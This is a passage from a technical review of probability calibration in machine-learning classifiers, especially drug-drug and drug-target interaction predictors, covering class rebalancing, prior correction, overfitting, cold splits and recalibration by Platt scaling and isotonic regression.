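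SMOTE barely changed how well the logistic regression ranked people by risk (the AUC was 0.887 without it and 0.888 with it), but the calibration error grew tenfold. If nearly all of that error was overestimation, the average predicted risk was about 29 percent in a group where 11 percent fell ill. A second dataset had little imbalance to correct, since 250 of its 400 patients had the disease, and the ECE of the logistic regression rose only from 0.009 to 0.015 with SMOTE.

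Prior shift would produce this pattern, but the study is weak evidence for the exact numbers, partly because it had only 56 events. Chouit and colleagues also describe capping accuracy and AUC at 0.95 and adding noise to performance estimates that varied suspiciously little between rounds of testing. They don't say whether either step affected the calibration figures.

### When undersampling leaves too little data

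Liu's tests on five public datasets show the differences between the methods most clearly. The average ECE across random forests and gradient boosting was 0.052 with the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE increased the ECE by only 0.009 and raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867.

The worst case was a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, about 70 negatives for each positive. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395, but it also reduced the training set to about 50 cases. To separate the effects of class balance and training set size, Liu ran a control with models trained on a balanced random sample of about 50 cases, which had an ECE of 0.397. Liu concludes that the extreme error came mostly from the tiny training set.

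The control does not fully support that conclusion, because the control sample was also balanced. At the natural prevalence of 1.4 percent, a random sample of 50 cases would contain fewer than one positive on average. A model trained on it would give nearly everyone a score close to zero. Those scores would be useless for ranking but would produce a low ECE, because so few cases in the dataset are positive. More likely, the small sample and the balancing worked together. With so few examples, the model could not tell the classes apart, so its scores stayed near the proportion of positives in its training data, which balancing had raised to one half.

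On a larger dataset with about three negatives per positive, undersampling still left roughly 3,000 training cases, yet the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.123. With that many cases left, prior shift is the likely explanation. Interaction predictors resemble this case more than the one with 50 examples, since they have thousands of listed pairs. Drawing new negatives in every epoch, as Liang and Zhang do, loses even less information, but each epoch is still half positive, so the scores shift just as much.

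### When the formula fails

The correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in training and in use, as it is with random undersampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction of this kind for models trained on balanced data and tests it in simulations and on patient data from the International Stroke Trial. The uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the correction generally improved their calibration.

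Liu tried the formula on gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, and it did not help. The average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu's explanation is that the artificial positives change the mix of features among positives and therefore the likelihood ratio. Isotonic regression, which fits its correction to held-out cases instead of assuming one, reduced the ECE to 0.026.

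A further reason, based on Andersen's figures, is that the formula seems to work after SMOTE for some models but not others. The gradient-boosting model for deaths in intensive care had an intercept of only −0.36 after SMOTE, whereas the formula implies −3.03. Applying the full correction would have made the predicted odds about 14 times too low. For the logistic regression on coronary disease, the measured intercept after SMOTE was −2.05 and the implied one −2.08, so the formula would have removed nearly all of the average error. The only way to tell whether the formula works for a given model is to check the result on real cases.

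Hand-picked negatives also distort probabilities in interaction prediction. If a team trains on the unlisted pairs that look least like known interactions, features typical of known interactions will be rarer among the training negatives than among real non-interacting pairs, and the likelihood ratio for those features will be too high. Prior correction does not fix this error. Choosing difficult negatives, such as protein pairs that share a partner, makes the likelihood ratio too low. A team that wants to use the formula should draw its negatives at random and record the class ratio.

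### Class weights

Some researchers leave the data alone and give the rarer class more weight in the loss. For a model that minimises the weighted loss, this has the same effect as duplicating positives. If every positive counts w times as much as a negative, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest when

score odds = w × true odds

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a published model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125, so w is 124. With these weights, a fully trained model would give a person with a true risk of 0.1 percent a score of 0.11, and a person with a true risk of 1 percent a score of 0.56. According to the review, the effect of the weights is visible in the model's calibration curves.

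In Liu's tests, class weights raised the average ECE by only 0.006, and Liu recommends them where calibrated probabilities matter. That advice may not apply to neural networks. Liu's random forests grew each tree until every leaf contained a single class, and a leaf with only positives predicts a positive whatever their weight. Giving positives extra weight does inflate the probabilities of a neural network trained to minimise the weighted loss, unless the network memorises its training data. Dividing the network's predicted odds by w, the relative weight on positives, should correct this for the same reason that the prior-shift formula works.

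### What rebalancing is good for

Rebalancing can improve a model's ranking. In Carriero's simulations where 2 percent of cases were events, every imbalance correction improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests, although the same corrections made XGBoost worse. In one of Andersen's datasets, with 3.7 million glucose readings, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, so anyone using that model for probabilities would have had to recalibrate it.

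The strongest support for SMOTE, a method of creating artificial cases, comes from an independent benchmark by Kovács (2019), which Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) describe in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. Kovács compared 85 such methods on 104 datasets. Plain SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. The benchmark did not include strong ensembles of trees, and in Intharah and colleagues' own comparison, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting.

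Their comparison also explains why SMOTE has a good reputation. Across all the models they tested, SMOTE gave a higher G-mean than the original data 83.5 percent of the time. The G-mean combines the accuracy on each class at a fixed cutoff. SMOTE gave a higher AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff, only 49.7 percent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving scores across the cutoff.

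Few developers of such methods could have noticed the harm to calibration. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies of imbalanced data, and none reports a measure of calibration. Sixty-nine of the studies propose a new method. Of these, 68 conclude that their own method is the best, and only three compare it with simply moving the cutoff. The review estimates that 37 percent of papers applying SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. In those papers, the test set is also artificially balanced and contains near copies of training cases, so even a calibration plot would look reassuring.

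Smaller training sets also save computing time. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, studied TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and classifies new cases without further training. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples, so undersampling, which discards some of them, reduces it. Over 11 datasets, undersampling raised the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 0.710 to 0.779. Moving the cutoff instead raised it to 0.793 but did not save computation.

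McDowell and colleagues always tested TabPFN on balanced data, so the bias towards the larger class that they describe when its examples are imbalanced looks like prior shift in reverse. If 5 percent of the examples are positive but half of the test cases are, a score that is correct for the population of the examples is too low for the test set. A score of 0.05 then corresponds to an even chance in the test set, which is why the best cutoff was close to the share of positives among the examples.

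Sampling is particularly useful in interaction prediction. The protein network used by KC and colleagues has 672 unlisted pairs for every listed one, and training on all 15.7 million pairs would use most of the computation on easy negatives. Random sampling followed by prior correction avoids this. The usual practice is the same except that it omits the correction, which takes one line of code.

### Precision when interactions are rare

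A laboratory that tests every pair above a cutoff cares about precision, the share of those pairs that really interact. Prevalence affects precision through the same application of Bayes' rule. Intharah and colleagues give the formula

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR is the share of interacting pairs that the model flags, and FPR is the share of other pairs that it flags by mistake. In terms of odds, the precision odds are the prevalence odds multiplied by TPR/FPR, which plays the part of the likelihood ratio for the whole group above the cutoff.

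The next table applies this to a hypothetical protein model that finds 90 percent of interactions. The last column uses the listed share from the protein network above.

| Non-interacting pairs flagged by mistake | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 67% | 15% | 3% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 48% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 57% |

With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the model looks almost perfect on a balanced test. Among all 15.7 million protein pairs, it would find about 21,000 of the 23,322 listed interactions but also flag about 157,000 unlisted pairs, giving a precision of about 12 percent. That estimate is low because some of the unlisted pairs would be real interactions that nobody has recorded. But even if 20,000 of the unlisted pairs were real, at least three quarters of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

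To reach a precision of 99 percent at the listed prevalence, the model could wrongly flag only about 212 pairs, or 1 in every 74,000 non-interacting pairs. A balanced test is far too small to detect an error rate that low. KC and colleagues kept 4,664 listed protein pairs for testing. If a model made no mistakes on an equal number of random pairs, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.06 percent at 95 percent confidence, and its precision among all pairs as low as 68 percent. A test could easily include hundreds of thousands of unlisted pairs, but it would then be hard to find out which of the flagged ones really interact.

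The formula for precision assumes that the test negatives resemble the pairs the model will later score. Zhang's harder negatives lowered average precision even though prevalence did not change. A laboratory that searches among related proteins, where many pairs share partners, could therefore get lower precision than the table shows, unless interactions are also more common among those proteins.

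### Errors that add to prior shift

Prior correction assumes that 99 in 100 pairs with a score of 0.99 would interact if half of all pairs did. Suppose the network is overconfident, like the model in the earlier example, and only 91 in 100 would. The true likelihood ratio is then about 10 instead of 99. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the chance that A and B interact is 9 percent, whereas the formula applied to the raw score gives 50 percent.

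An error of 8 percentage points on a balanced test has become an error of 41 points. When interactions are rare, small errors at the top of the scale grow, because true probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 look similar but differ tenfold in odds. A team should therefore check that the scores are calibrated on held-out pairs with the same balance as the training data before adjusting for prevalence.

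## Overfitting and unfamiliar drugs or proteins

A network can train on correct labels at the right prevalence and still give scores that are too extreme, because it fits its training pairs better than it predicts new ones. The problem usually gets worse when a pair includes a drug or protein missing from the training data, and ordinary random test sets contain almost no such pairs.

### How training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

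Suppose a network already classifies every training pair correctly. Doubling all its logits would not change any classifications, but it would lower the cross-entropy, so training keeps moving the logits further from zero. On new pairs, the network might be right only 90 percent of the time. The table shows what happens as the logits grow, assuming for simplicity that they all have the same magnitude.

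| Size of logit | Score for a predicted interaction | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 0.470 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.692 |

The training loss is lowest in the last row, but the test loss is lowest in the first row, where the score matches the accuracy. A developer who checks only test accuracy or AUC sees no difference between the three rows.

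Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made this problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the cross-entropy on test images got worse, so the network was classifying more accurately but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Its average confidence ended up well above its accuracy, whereas the two nearly matched in an older five-layer network.

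Calibration also got worse as Guo and colleagues made their networks deeper or wider, and as they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits the size of the logits. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would have left the network overconfident.

### Whether larger networks are worse

Guo and colleagues did not claim that model size causes overconfidence, and later work has weakened the evidence for a link. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that architecture affected calibration more than size did. The newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that slide small filters across an image).

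Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite fault in recent image classifiers, which were underconfident on familiar kinds of photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate model. On four sets of medical images, networks with convolutions were better calibrated than those without, the reverse of the 2021 finding. Interaction data probably resemble the medical images more than the web photographs, because they also have few labels and few classes.

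Making a model larger does not reliably help either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, all answering questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven.

Small models can also be overconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large dataset and few parameters. The effect can be too small to matter, as in the earlier simulation where a regression fitted to 10,000 patients had a calibration slope of 1.00. But neither the size nor the architecture of an interaction predictor is enough to tell whether its predictions of 0.99 are too high.

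### Choosing a model by the wrong measure

For drug-target models, the most detailed evidence on overfitting comes from Friesacher and colleagues, who trained separate networks for three proteins. CYP3A4 breaks down many drugs, so blocking it often causes drug interactions. MAO-A is an enzyme targeted by drugs for depression and other disorders. hERG is a channel in the heart, and blocking it can cause severe cardiac side effects.

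The team took 7,619 results for CYP3A4, 2,917 for MAO-A and 9,558 for hERG from the ChEMBL database. About a quarter of the compounds counted as active for CYP3A4 and MAO-A. For hERG, 8 percent counted as active because the cutoff was stricter, at about 0.3 micromoles per litre.

They then grouped the compounds by chemical similarity and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing. A test compound therefore had few close relatives in the training data, much like a new drug candidate. A random split would have spread nearly identical molecules across all three sets and made the results look better.

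The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of at most 130 units. Before training such a network, a developer has to choose its hyperparameters, here the size of the hidden layer, the learning rate, the weight decay and the dropout rate. The team searched a grid of 2,450 combinations and picked the best on the validation compounds by four different criteria: the AUC, accuracy, cross-entropy loss and adaptive calibration error (ACE). The test results were:

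| Criterion | CYP3A4: ECE | AUC | MAO-A: ECE | AUC | hERG: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.180 | 0.768 | 0.238 | 0.695 | 0.076 | 0.761 |
| Accuracy | 0.149 | 0.780 | 0.221 | 0.708 | 0.103 | 0.693 |
| Loss | 0.070 | 0.798 | 0.170 | 0.722 | 0.029 | 0.806 |
| ACE | 0.068 | 0.787 | 0.100 | 0.746 | 0.033 | 0.774 |

Selecting models by AUC or accuracy gave worse calibration for all three proteins than selecting them by loss. Selecting by AUC also gave worse ranking, with a lower test AUC than selecting by loss. Friesacher and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting.

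The training results in the appendix to Friesacher (2025) support that explanation. The CYP3A4 model chosen by AUC had an AUC of 0.9999 and an ACE of 0.001 on its training compounds, but an ACE of 0.171 on the test compounds. The model chosen by loss had a training ACE of 0.050, which rose only to 0.066 on the test compounds. A reliability diagram drawn from training data would therefore have favoured the model that was less well calibrated on the test compounds.

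Platt scaling, fitted on the validation compounds, easily removed most of the miscalibration in the AUC-tuned CYP3A4 model, cutting its ECE from 0.180 to 0.042. The AUC stayed at 0.768, so the ranking had not depended on the scores being extreme.

However, Platt scaling could not correct the AUC-tuned model's poorer ranking. After scaling, that model had a Brier score of 0.159, worse than the loss-tuned model's 0.151 without scaling and 0.147 with it. A team should therefore select by loss first and then recalibrate.

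### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. If repeated measurements of a compound fall on either side of the potency cutoff, its label is partly a matter of chance, and adding more compounds to the training set will not change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. If the compound belongs to a chemical family absent from training, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the model lacks information that further experiments could supply.

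A single network can give the same score for two different reasons, and the score doesn't show which applies. It may give 0.7 to a compound because 70 percent of similar compounds were active, or because the few features it recognises happen to add up to that number.

Friesacher and colleagues tested three methods that address the second problem by averaging the predictions of many networks that fit the training data about equally well. An average of 0.7 can come from networks that all predict 0.7 or from networks that predict 0.99, 0.95 and 0.16. In the latter case, the spread shows that the training data are not enough to determine the answer. Averaging also gives the user 0.7 instead of the 0.99 that the first network alone would have given.

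MC dropout gets varied predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on, passes each compound through the network many times (100 in this study) and averages the scores.

A deep ensemble consists of networks, here 50, that have the same design but are trained from different random starting weights. Training can lead to different solutions, especially if the design is large, so the networks' predictions may differ for unusual compounds.

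A Bayesian last layer keeps the trained hidden layer and replaces only the final step with a logistic regression. The regression uses many sets of coefficients instead of one, drawn in proportion to how plausible each set is given the training data. Friesacher and colleagues drew theirs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the possible coefficients. Sampling every weight in a large network this way would take far too much computation.

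The next table gives the ECE of each method, and of Platt scaling, for the models chosen by loss.

| Method | CYP3A4 | MAO-A | hERG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.029 |
| MC dropout | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.082 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Platt scaling | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Deep ensemble with Platt scaling | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

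For CYP3A4 and MAO-A, Platt scaling and the Bayesian last layer were the only methods that improved significantly on the single network. For hERG, only the Bayesian last layer did. Platt scaling halved the ECE for hERG but slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.0541 to 0.0547. There was also less to correct, because 92 percent of the compounds were inactive and the loss-tuned network was already fairly well calibrated.

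The ensembles improved calibration more for the models chosen by AUC, which had overfitted most. Averaging 50 networks cut the ECE from 0.180 to 0.114 for CYP3A4 and from 0.238 to 0.154 for MAO-A. Friesacher and colleagues suggest that ensembles help only when the individual networks are overconfident. That does not explain why the ensemble failed to improve calibration for the loss-tuned MAO-A model, whose near-perfect fit to its training data suggests that it was overconfident too.

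Their other explanation fits better. Networks this small may all arrive at nearly the same solution, so averaging 50 of them would change little. The AUC for MAO-A also barely changed, from 0.722 to 0.721. Larger networks might differ more from each other and gain more from averaging, but the study did not test any.

MC dropout's calibration was erratic. For CYP3A4, its ECE was 0.045 when hyperparameters were chosen by accuracy and 0.255 when they were chosen by ACE. This may be because MC dropout can pull scores towards 0.5, which is too high for most compounds when only 8 or 25 percent are active.

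The Bayesian last layer was the only one of the three that was competitive with Platt scaling, and part of its success may likewise come from using the validation compounds. The team used them to choose how strongly to keep the coefficients near zero, which already has a calibrating effect. Training took about 175 minutes, compared with seven and a half for the single network.

The test was favourable to both methods in that the validation compounds, like the test compounds, came from separate clusters. Any correction fitted to them therefore reflected how the network behaves on unfamiliar chemistry. Validation compounds picked at random would have been more like the training data and led to a smaller correction.

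### Why random splits hide the problem

In Friesacher's study the protein was always the same, so only the compound could be new. In an interaction network, either or both members of a pair can be new.

A random split of the listed pairs almost never tests a model on unfamiliar drugs. In the drug network that KC and colleagues used, the average drug has 64 listed partners. If 70 percent of the pairs are used for training, about 45 of that drug's pairs are in the training set, so a test pair is almost always a new combination of two familiar drugs.

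A model can exploit this without learning any chemistry. Imagine 1,000 drugs, of which 100 have been studied heavily, and a model that knows only which drugs those are. With equal numbers of listed and unlisted pairs in training, it would learn these scores:

| Pair | Share listed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two heavily studied drugs | 80% | 0.99 |
| One heavily studied drug | 20% | 0.82 |
| Two other drugs | 1% | 0.16 |

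A model that only counts a drug's listed partners would have an AUC of 0.86 on a random split, although it could not tell one heavily studied drug from another. A newly marketed drug has no listed partners, so the model would treat it like any little-studied drug, whatever its structure.

The review *Drug-Target Interaction/Affinity Prediction* (2025) describes a test for such shortcuts. In a label-reversal dataset, each compound appears in only one class during training and only in the opposite class during testing, so a model that has memorised which compounds tend to be active will do worse than chance.

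The more common remedy is a cold split, which keeps some drugs or proteins out of training altogether. Park and Marcotte drew attention to the need for this in 2012, when they grouped test pairs of proteins by how many of the two had appeared in training.

| Members absent from training | Names for the test |
|---|---|
| None | Random split, warm start, unseen pair |
| One | Cold drug, cold target, unseen drug |
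| Both | Fully cold, entity-disjoint |

A cold split can still be too easy a test if a new drug is a slightly altered version of one in the training data. Splitting by chemical cluster, as Friesacher and colleagues did, avoids this problem, and grouping proteins by family would do the same for targets.

### Results with new drugs and proteins

The clearest calibration figures for new drugs come from *A Description-Derived Drug-Drug Interaction Benchmark Reveals Split-Dependent Molecular Representation Rankings* (2026). The task is to sort drug pairs into six categories. The figures for the leading model on each split were:

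| Drugs absent from training | Balanced accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.991 | 0.019 |
| One | 62% | 0.887 | 0.171 |
| Both | 42% | 0.758 | 0.318 |

The ECE was nine times as high with one new drug as on the random split, and nearly seventeen times as high with two. If most of that error is overconfidence, as seems likely, the average confidence for two new drugs was about 30 percentage points above the accuracy. The leading model on the random split had a different design from the one that led on the other two splits, so the table doesn't compare the same model across all three. As with MARD, the ECE measures confidence in the chosen category, not in whether the drugs interact.

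An average over all pairs can hide errors of this size. Suppose a model trained on 1,900 drugs then scores every pair among those drugs and 100 new ones. About 90 percent of the pairs contain no new drug, 9.5 percent contain one and 0.25 percent contain two. With the ECEs above, the overall ECE would be at most 0.034, even though the ECE for pairs of one new drug and one older drug would be 0.171.

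Other studies report the same drop in ranking performance without measuring calibration. *Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that predict which of two drugs changes the other's metabolism, and in which direction. All ten had an AUC of at least 0.96 when both drugs were familiar. Their AUCs fell to between 0.86 and 0.89 when one drug was new, and to between 0.75 and 0.81 when both were.

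The team's own model, the best of the ten, chose the correct answer out of four 92.5 percent of the time for familiar drugs and 55.1 percent of the time when both drugs were new. If its confidence on new drugs matched its accuracy on familiar ones, that confidence would be about 37 percentage points too high. Xu and colleagues also tried three pretrained chemical models of different sizes as components, and the larger ones did not reliably do better on new drugs.

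Training on more drugs seems to improve predictions for new ones. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Scale Graph Neural Process with Cross-Drug Co-Attention*, report an AUC of 0.994 on familiar drugs and 0.751 on new ones. With only 10 percent of the training drugs, the AUC on new drugs was 0.512, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.573 with 40 percent of the drugs and 0.693 with 80 percent, and showed no sign of levelling off.

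For pairs of a drug and a protein, it matters which member is new. *GRAM-DTI* (2025) gives AUCs for one model on four datasets:

| Dataset | Neither new | New drug | New protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanishi_08 | 0.977 | 0.828 | 0.955 |
| Hetionet | 0.981 | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| Activation | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.834 |
| Inhibition | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.823 |

The drop was larger for new drugs on the first two datasets and for new proteins on the other two. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that performs well on new drugs will also perform well on new proteins.

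The model also misses interactions that involve new drugs. On Yamanishi_08, it found 80 percent of the interactions between familiar drugs and proteins but only 20 percent of those that involved new drugs. Its accuracy was still 92 percent, because most pairs were negative. A low score for a new drug is therefore weak evidence that no interaction exists.

Some models stay well calibrated on unfamiliar molecules. MARD's ECE hardly changed on unseen drugs. *Structure-Aware Prediction of PROTAC-Mediated Protein Degradability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) concerns PROTACs, molecules that link a target protein to an E3 ligase, an enzyme that marks proteins for destruction. The model's ECE was only 0.029 on targets absent from training, but 0.123 on unseen ligases.

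The model was well calibrated on unseen targets but had little ability to tell positive from negative cases. Its Brier score was 0.240 and its cross-entropy 0.674, compared with 0.250 and 0.693 for a model that always predicts 0.5. On unseen ligases, the Brier score was better, at 0.189, despite the higher ECE. The model stayed calibrated on new targets mainly because it gave moderate scores, which leaves few predictions near 0.99 to act on.

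### Whether averaging lowers confidence on unfamiliar pairs

Nothing in an ordinary network's design makes its predictions less confident when a drug is unusual. For example, suppose a model has a single feature x, was trained on values between −1 and 1, and has a logit of 2.3x. At x = 1, the edge of the training range, the score is 0.91. Unusual drugs with x = 2 and x = 3 get scores of 0.99 and 0.999, although both values are well outside that range.

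A Bayesian last layer allows for uncertainty in the coefficient. If the plausible values are centred on 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1.15, the average score at x = 2 is 0.94 instead of 0.99. However large x gets, the average stays below 0.98, because about 2 percent of the plausible coefficients are negative. The method makes extrapolated scores less extreme but does not return them to the base rate.

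If the hidden layer turns a new kind of molecule into the same numbers as a familiar one, the last layer cannot distinguish them, and the score will be as confident for the new molecule as for the familiar one. A deep ensemble is more likely to detect the difference because its networks have different hidden layers, but only if those layers respond differently to the new molecule.

Real drug-discovery data partly support these methods. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) uses a pharmaceutical company's internal measurements and holds back later results for testing, so that the test compounds reflect how the company's chemistry changed over time. In general, the methods that account for gaps in what the model has learned gave less confident predictions for compounds unlike the training data.

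Lower confidence did not always mean better probabilities. Methods that improve calibration on familiar data often failed to do so on shifted data. Recalibrating deep ensembles with Platt scaling and a related method helped less when the compounds were less similar to those used to fit the correction. Conformal methods, which output sets of possible labels, face a similar difficulty.

Recalibration can even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier called EVA on ordinary photographs and tested it on corrupted ones. At the two highest of five levels of corruption, the ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with the correction than without it. EVA had been underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence. Corruption then lowered its accuracy more than its confidence, so the added confidence increased the calibration error.

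Without recalibration, the newer models in that study had an ECE 0.022 to 0.037 lower on a fresh set of photographs than on the original set, because the shift cancelled part of their underconfidence. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older models, which were already overconfident on the original set. An interaction predictor that is already overconfident on familiar drugs is more likely to behave like the older models, with worse calibration on unfamiliar drugs.

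Some networks output their uncertainty as a second number. Yan and colleagues' model gives each drug pair a score and a variance. The variance does not alter the score, so drugs A and B could get a score of 0.99 with a variance high enough to indicate that the prediction is unreliable. A pharmacist who saw only the score would miss this warning.

The network also has to learn the variance from the training pairs. The loss term that trains it is lowest when the variance equals the squared error of the score. An overfitted network has errors close to zero on these pairs, so it can learn to predict a low variance for the same reason it learned extreme scores. Yan and colleagues judge the variance by how strongly it correlates with the squared error. A strong correlation would help a laboratory decide which predictions to check first, but would not show how often a score of 0.99 is right.

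## Recalibrating scores on held-out data

Balanced training, missing database entries, overfitting and unfamiliar drugs can all distort the same score, and nobody can work out from theory how large the combined error is for a particular network. Recalibration measures that error using labelled pairs that the network never trained on. A team compares the pairs' scores with their outcomes and fits a function that maps each score to an observed frequency, leaving the network unchanged.

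### Choosing the calibration set

Before fitting a recalibration map, the team has to decide which event the probability should describe and for which population. A map fitted to DrugBank labels gives the probability that DrugBank lists a drug pair as interacting, however good the fit. If a pharmacist wants the probability of a clinically significant interaction, the team needs a calibration set of drug pairs that patients actually take together and that experts have judged for clinical significance.

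The calibration set also has to have the same prevalence as the data the classifier will be used on. A set with one random pair for every listed pair has the same problem as balanced training, so the team would still need the prior-shift formula.

Gower, Iáñez Picazo and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by resampling in *Detecting adaptive introgression in human evolution using convolutional neural networks*. They looked for useful gene variants that humans acquired by interbreeding with Neanderthals or Denisovans and that natural selection then spread. They trained a network on simulated stretches of genome, starting from 100,000 simulations of each of three kinds: no selection, selection on a new human mutation, and selection on an acquired variant. Because the third kind is rare in real genomes, they resampled the simulations before fitting the calibration map. They used a ratio of 1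 to 0.1 to 0.02, which made the third kind 1.8 percent of the total. The skewed ratios made the strongest candidates stand out, whereas with even ratios they were hard to pick out among the large number of high-probability candidates.

Resampling also accounted for a change in the mix of negatives, which the prior-shift formula would have missed because it treats all negatives alike. The mix went from equal numbers of the first two kinds to ten of the first for each of the second. The network mistook the first kind for an acquired variant more often than it did the second, so negatives became harder to reject on average.

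The approach has two weaknesses. The ratio is an assumption, because nobody knows the true one. Gower and colleagues also fitted the map to their training simulations, which is risky if a network has overfitted. They saw no sign of overfitting on separate simulations, but that check did not cover real genomes, and at least three of their top European candidates looked like false positives on inspection.

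Matching the novelty of future cases matters as much as matching their prevalence. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* divides the history of each of 15 laboratory tests into five time spans. It trains models on the first one to three spans, calibrates them on the next, and tests them on the one after that. The calibration compounds are therefore newer than the training compounds, as future compounds will be. For drug pairs, a team could keep some drugs out of training and use them in the calibration set. If one in ten of the pharmacist's questions involves a newly marketed drug, then one in ten calibration pairs should include a drug that was kept out of training.

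The last step is to test the recalibration on further data. *A Deep Learning Framework for the Discovery of Natural-Product Candidate Binders*, which searches for compounds that bind an enzyme of fat metabolism, fits its recalibration map only to validation compounds. It chooses a cutoff using the corrected validation probabilities, then applies the map and cutoff unchanged to the test compounds.

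The test also needs a measure of calibration. *Drug–Target Interactions Prediction at Scale* builds Platt scaling into its model, Komet, but compares models by the area under the precision–recall curve. That measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the scaling improved calibration.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression on ten pairs

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the calibration set, with the network's logit z as the only feature:

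p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

This correction is the same regression that researchers use to measure the calibration slope. The team chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy on the calibration pairs.

Isotonic regression fits the function with the smallest squared error among all those that never decrease as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve shape. As in the stepped reliability diagram described earlier, the algorithm merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of pairs that interact would otherwise fall. Each pair's corrected probability is the share of pairs in its final group that interact.

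An imaginary calibration set of ten pairs shows the difference. The Platt fit gives a = −0.50 and b = 0.61.

| Score | Interacts | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | No | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | No | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | No | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.78 | 1 |
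| 0.98 | Yes | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.91 | 1 |

The pair at 0.20 interacts and the next two do not, so the algorithm merges all three into a group in which one third of pairs interact. The top three pairs all interact, so they do not have to merge with a lower group, and isotonic regression gives every score from 0.95 upwards a probability of exactly 1. The predicted probability that drugs A and B interact would rise from 99 to 100 percent on the evidence of three pairs. If the true probability at these scores were 80 percent, all three pairs would still interact about half the time.

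If a pair given a probability of 1 turns out not to interact, that single error makes the cross-entropy infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, recalibrated six kinds of model with 1,000 calibration cases each, and isotonic regression had an infinite cross-entropy on all six. *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*, a brain tumour study, reports a milder case. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score than Platt scaling (0.127 against 0.132) but a much worse cross-entropy (0.611 against 0.407), which is what a few very confident mistakes would produce.

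Platt scaling has a different problem at high scores, where it extrapolates beyond the calibration data. The highest score in those data is 0.99, but the fitted curve also maps 0.999 to 0.98 and 0.9999 to 0.99. Both results follow from the assumption that the corrected logit is a linear function of the original logit.

As a safeguard for small samples, Platt recommended fitting the curve to targets of (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(k₋ + 2) for negatives instead of 1 and 0, where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the targets are 0.86 and 0.14, and the corrected probability for A and B falls from 0.91 to 0.80. Predictions can still fall outside the two targets when the curve extrapolates, although Vovk and colleagues write that they never do. In this example, a score of 0.9999 gets 0.96.

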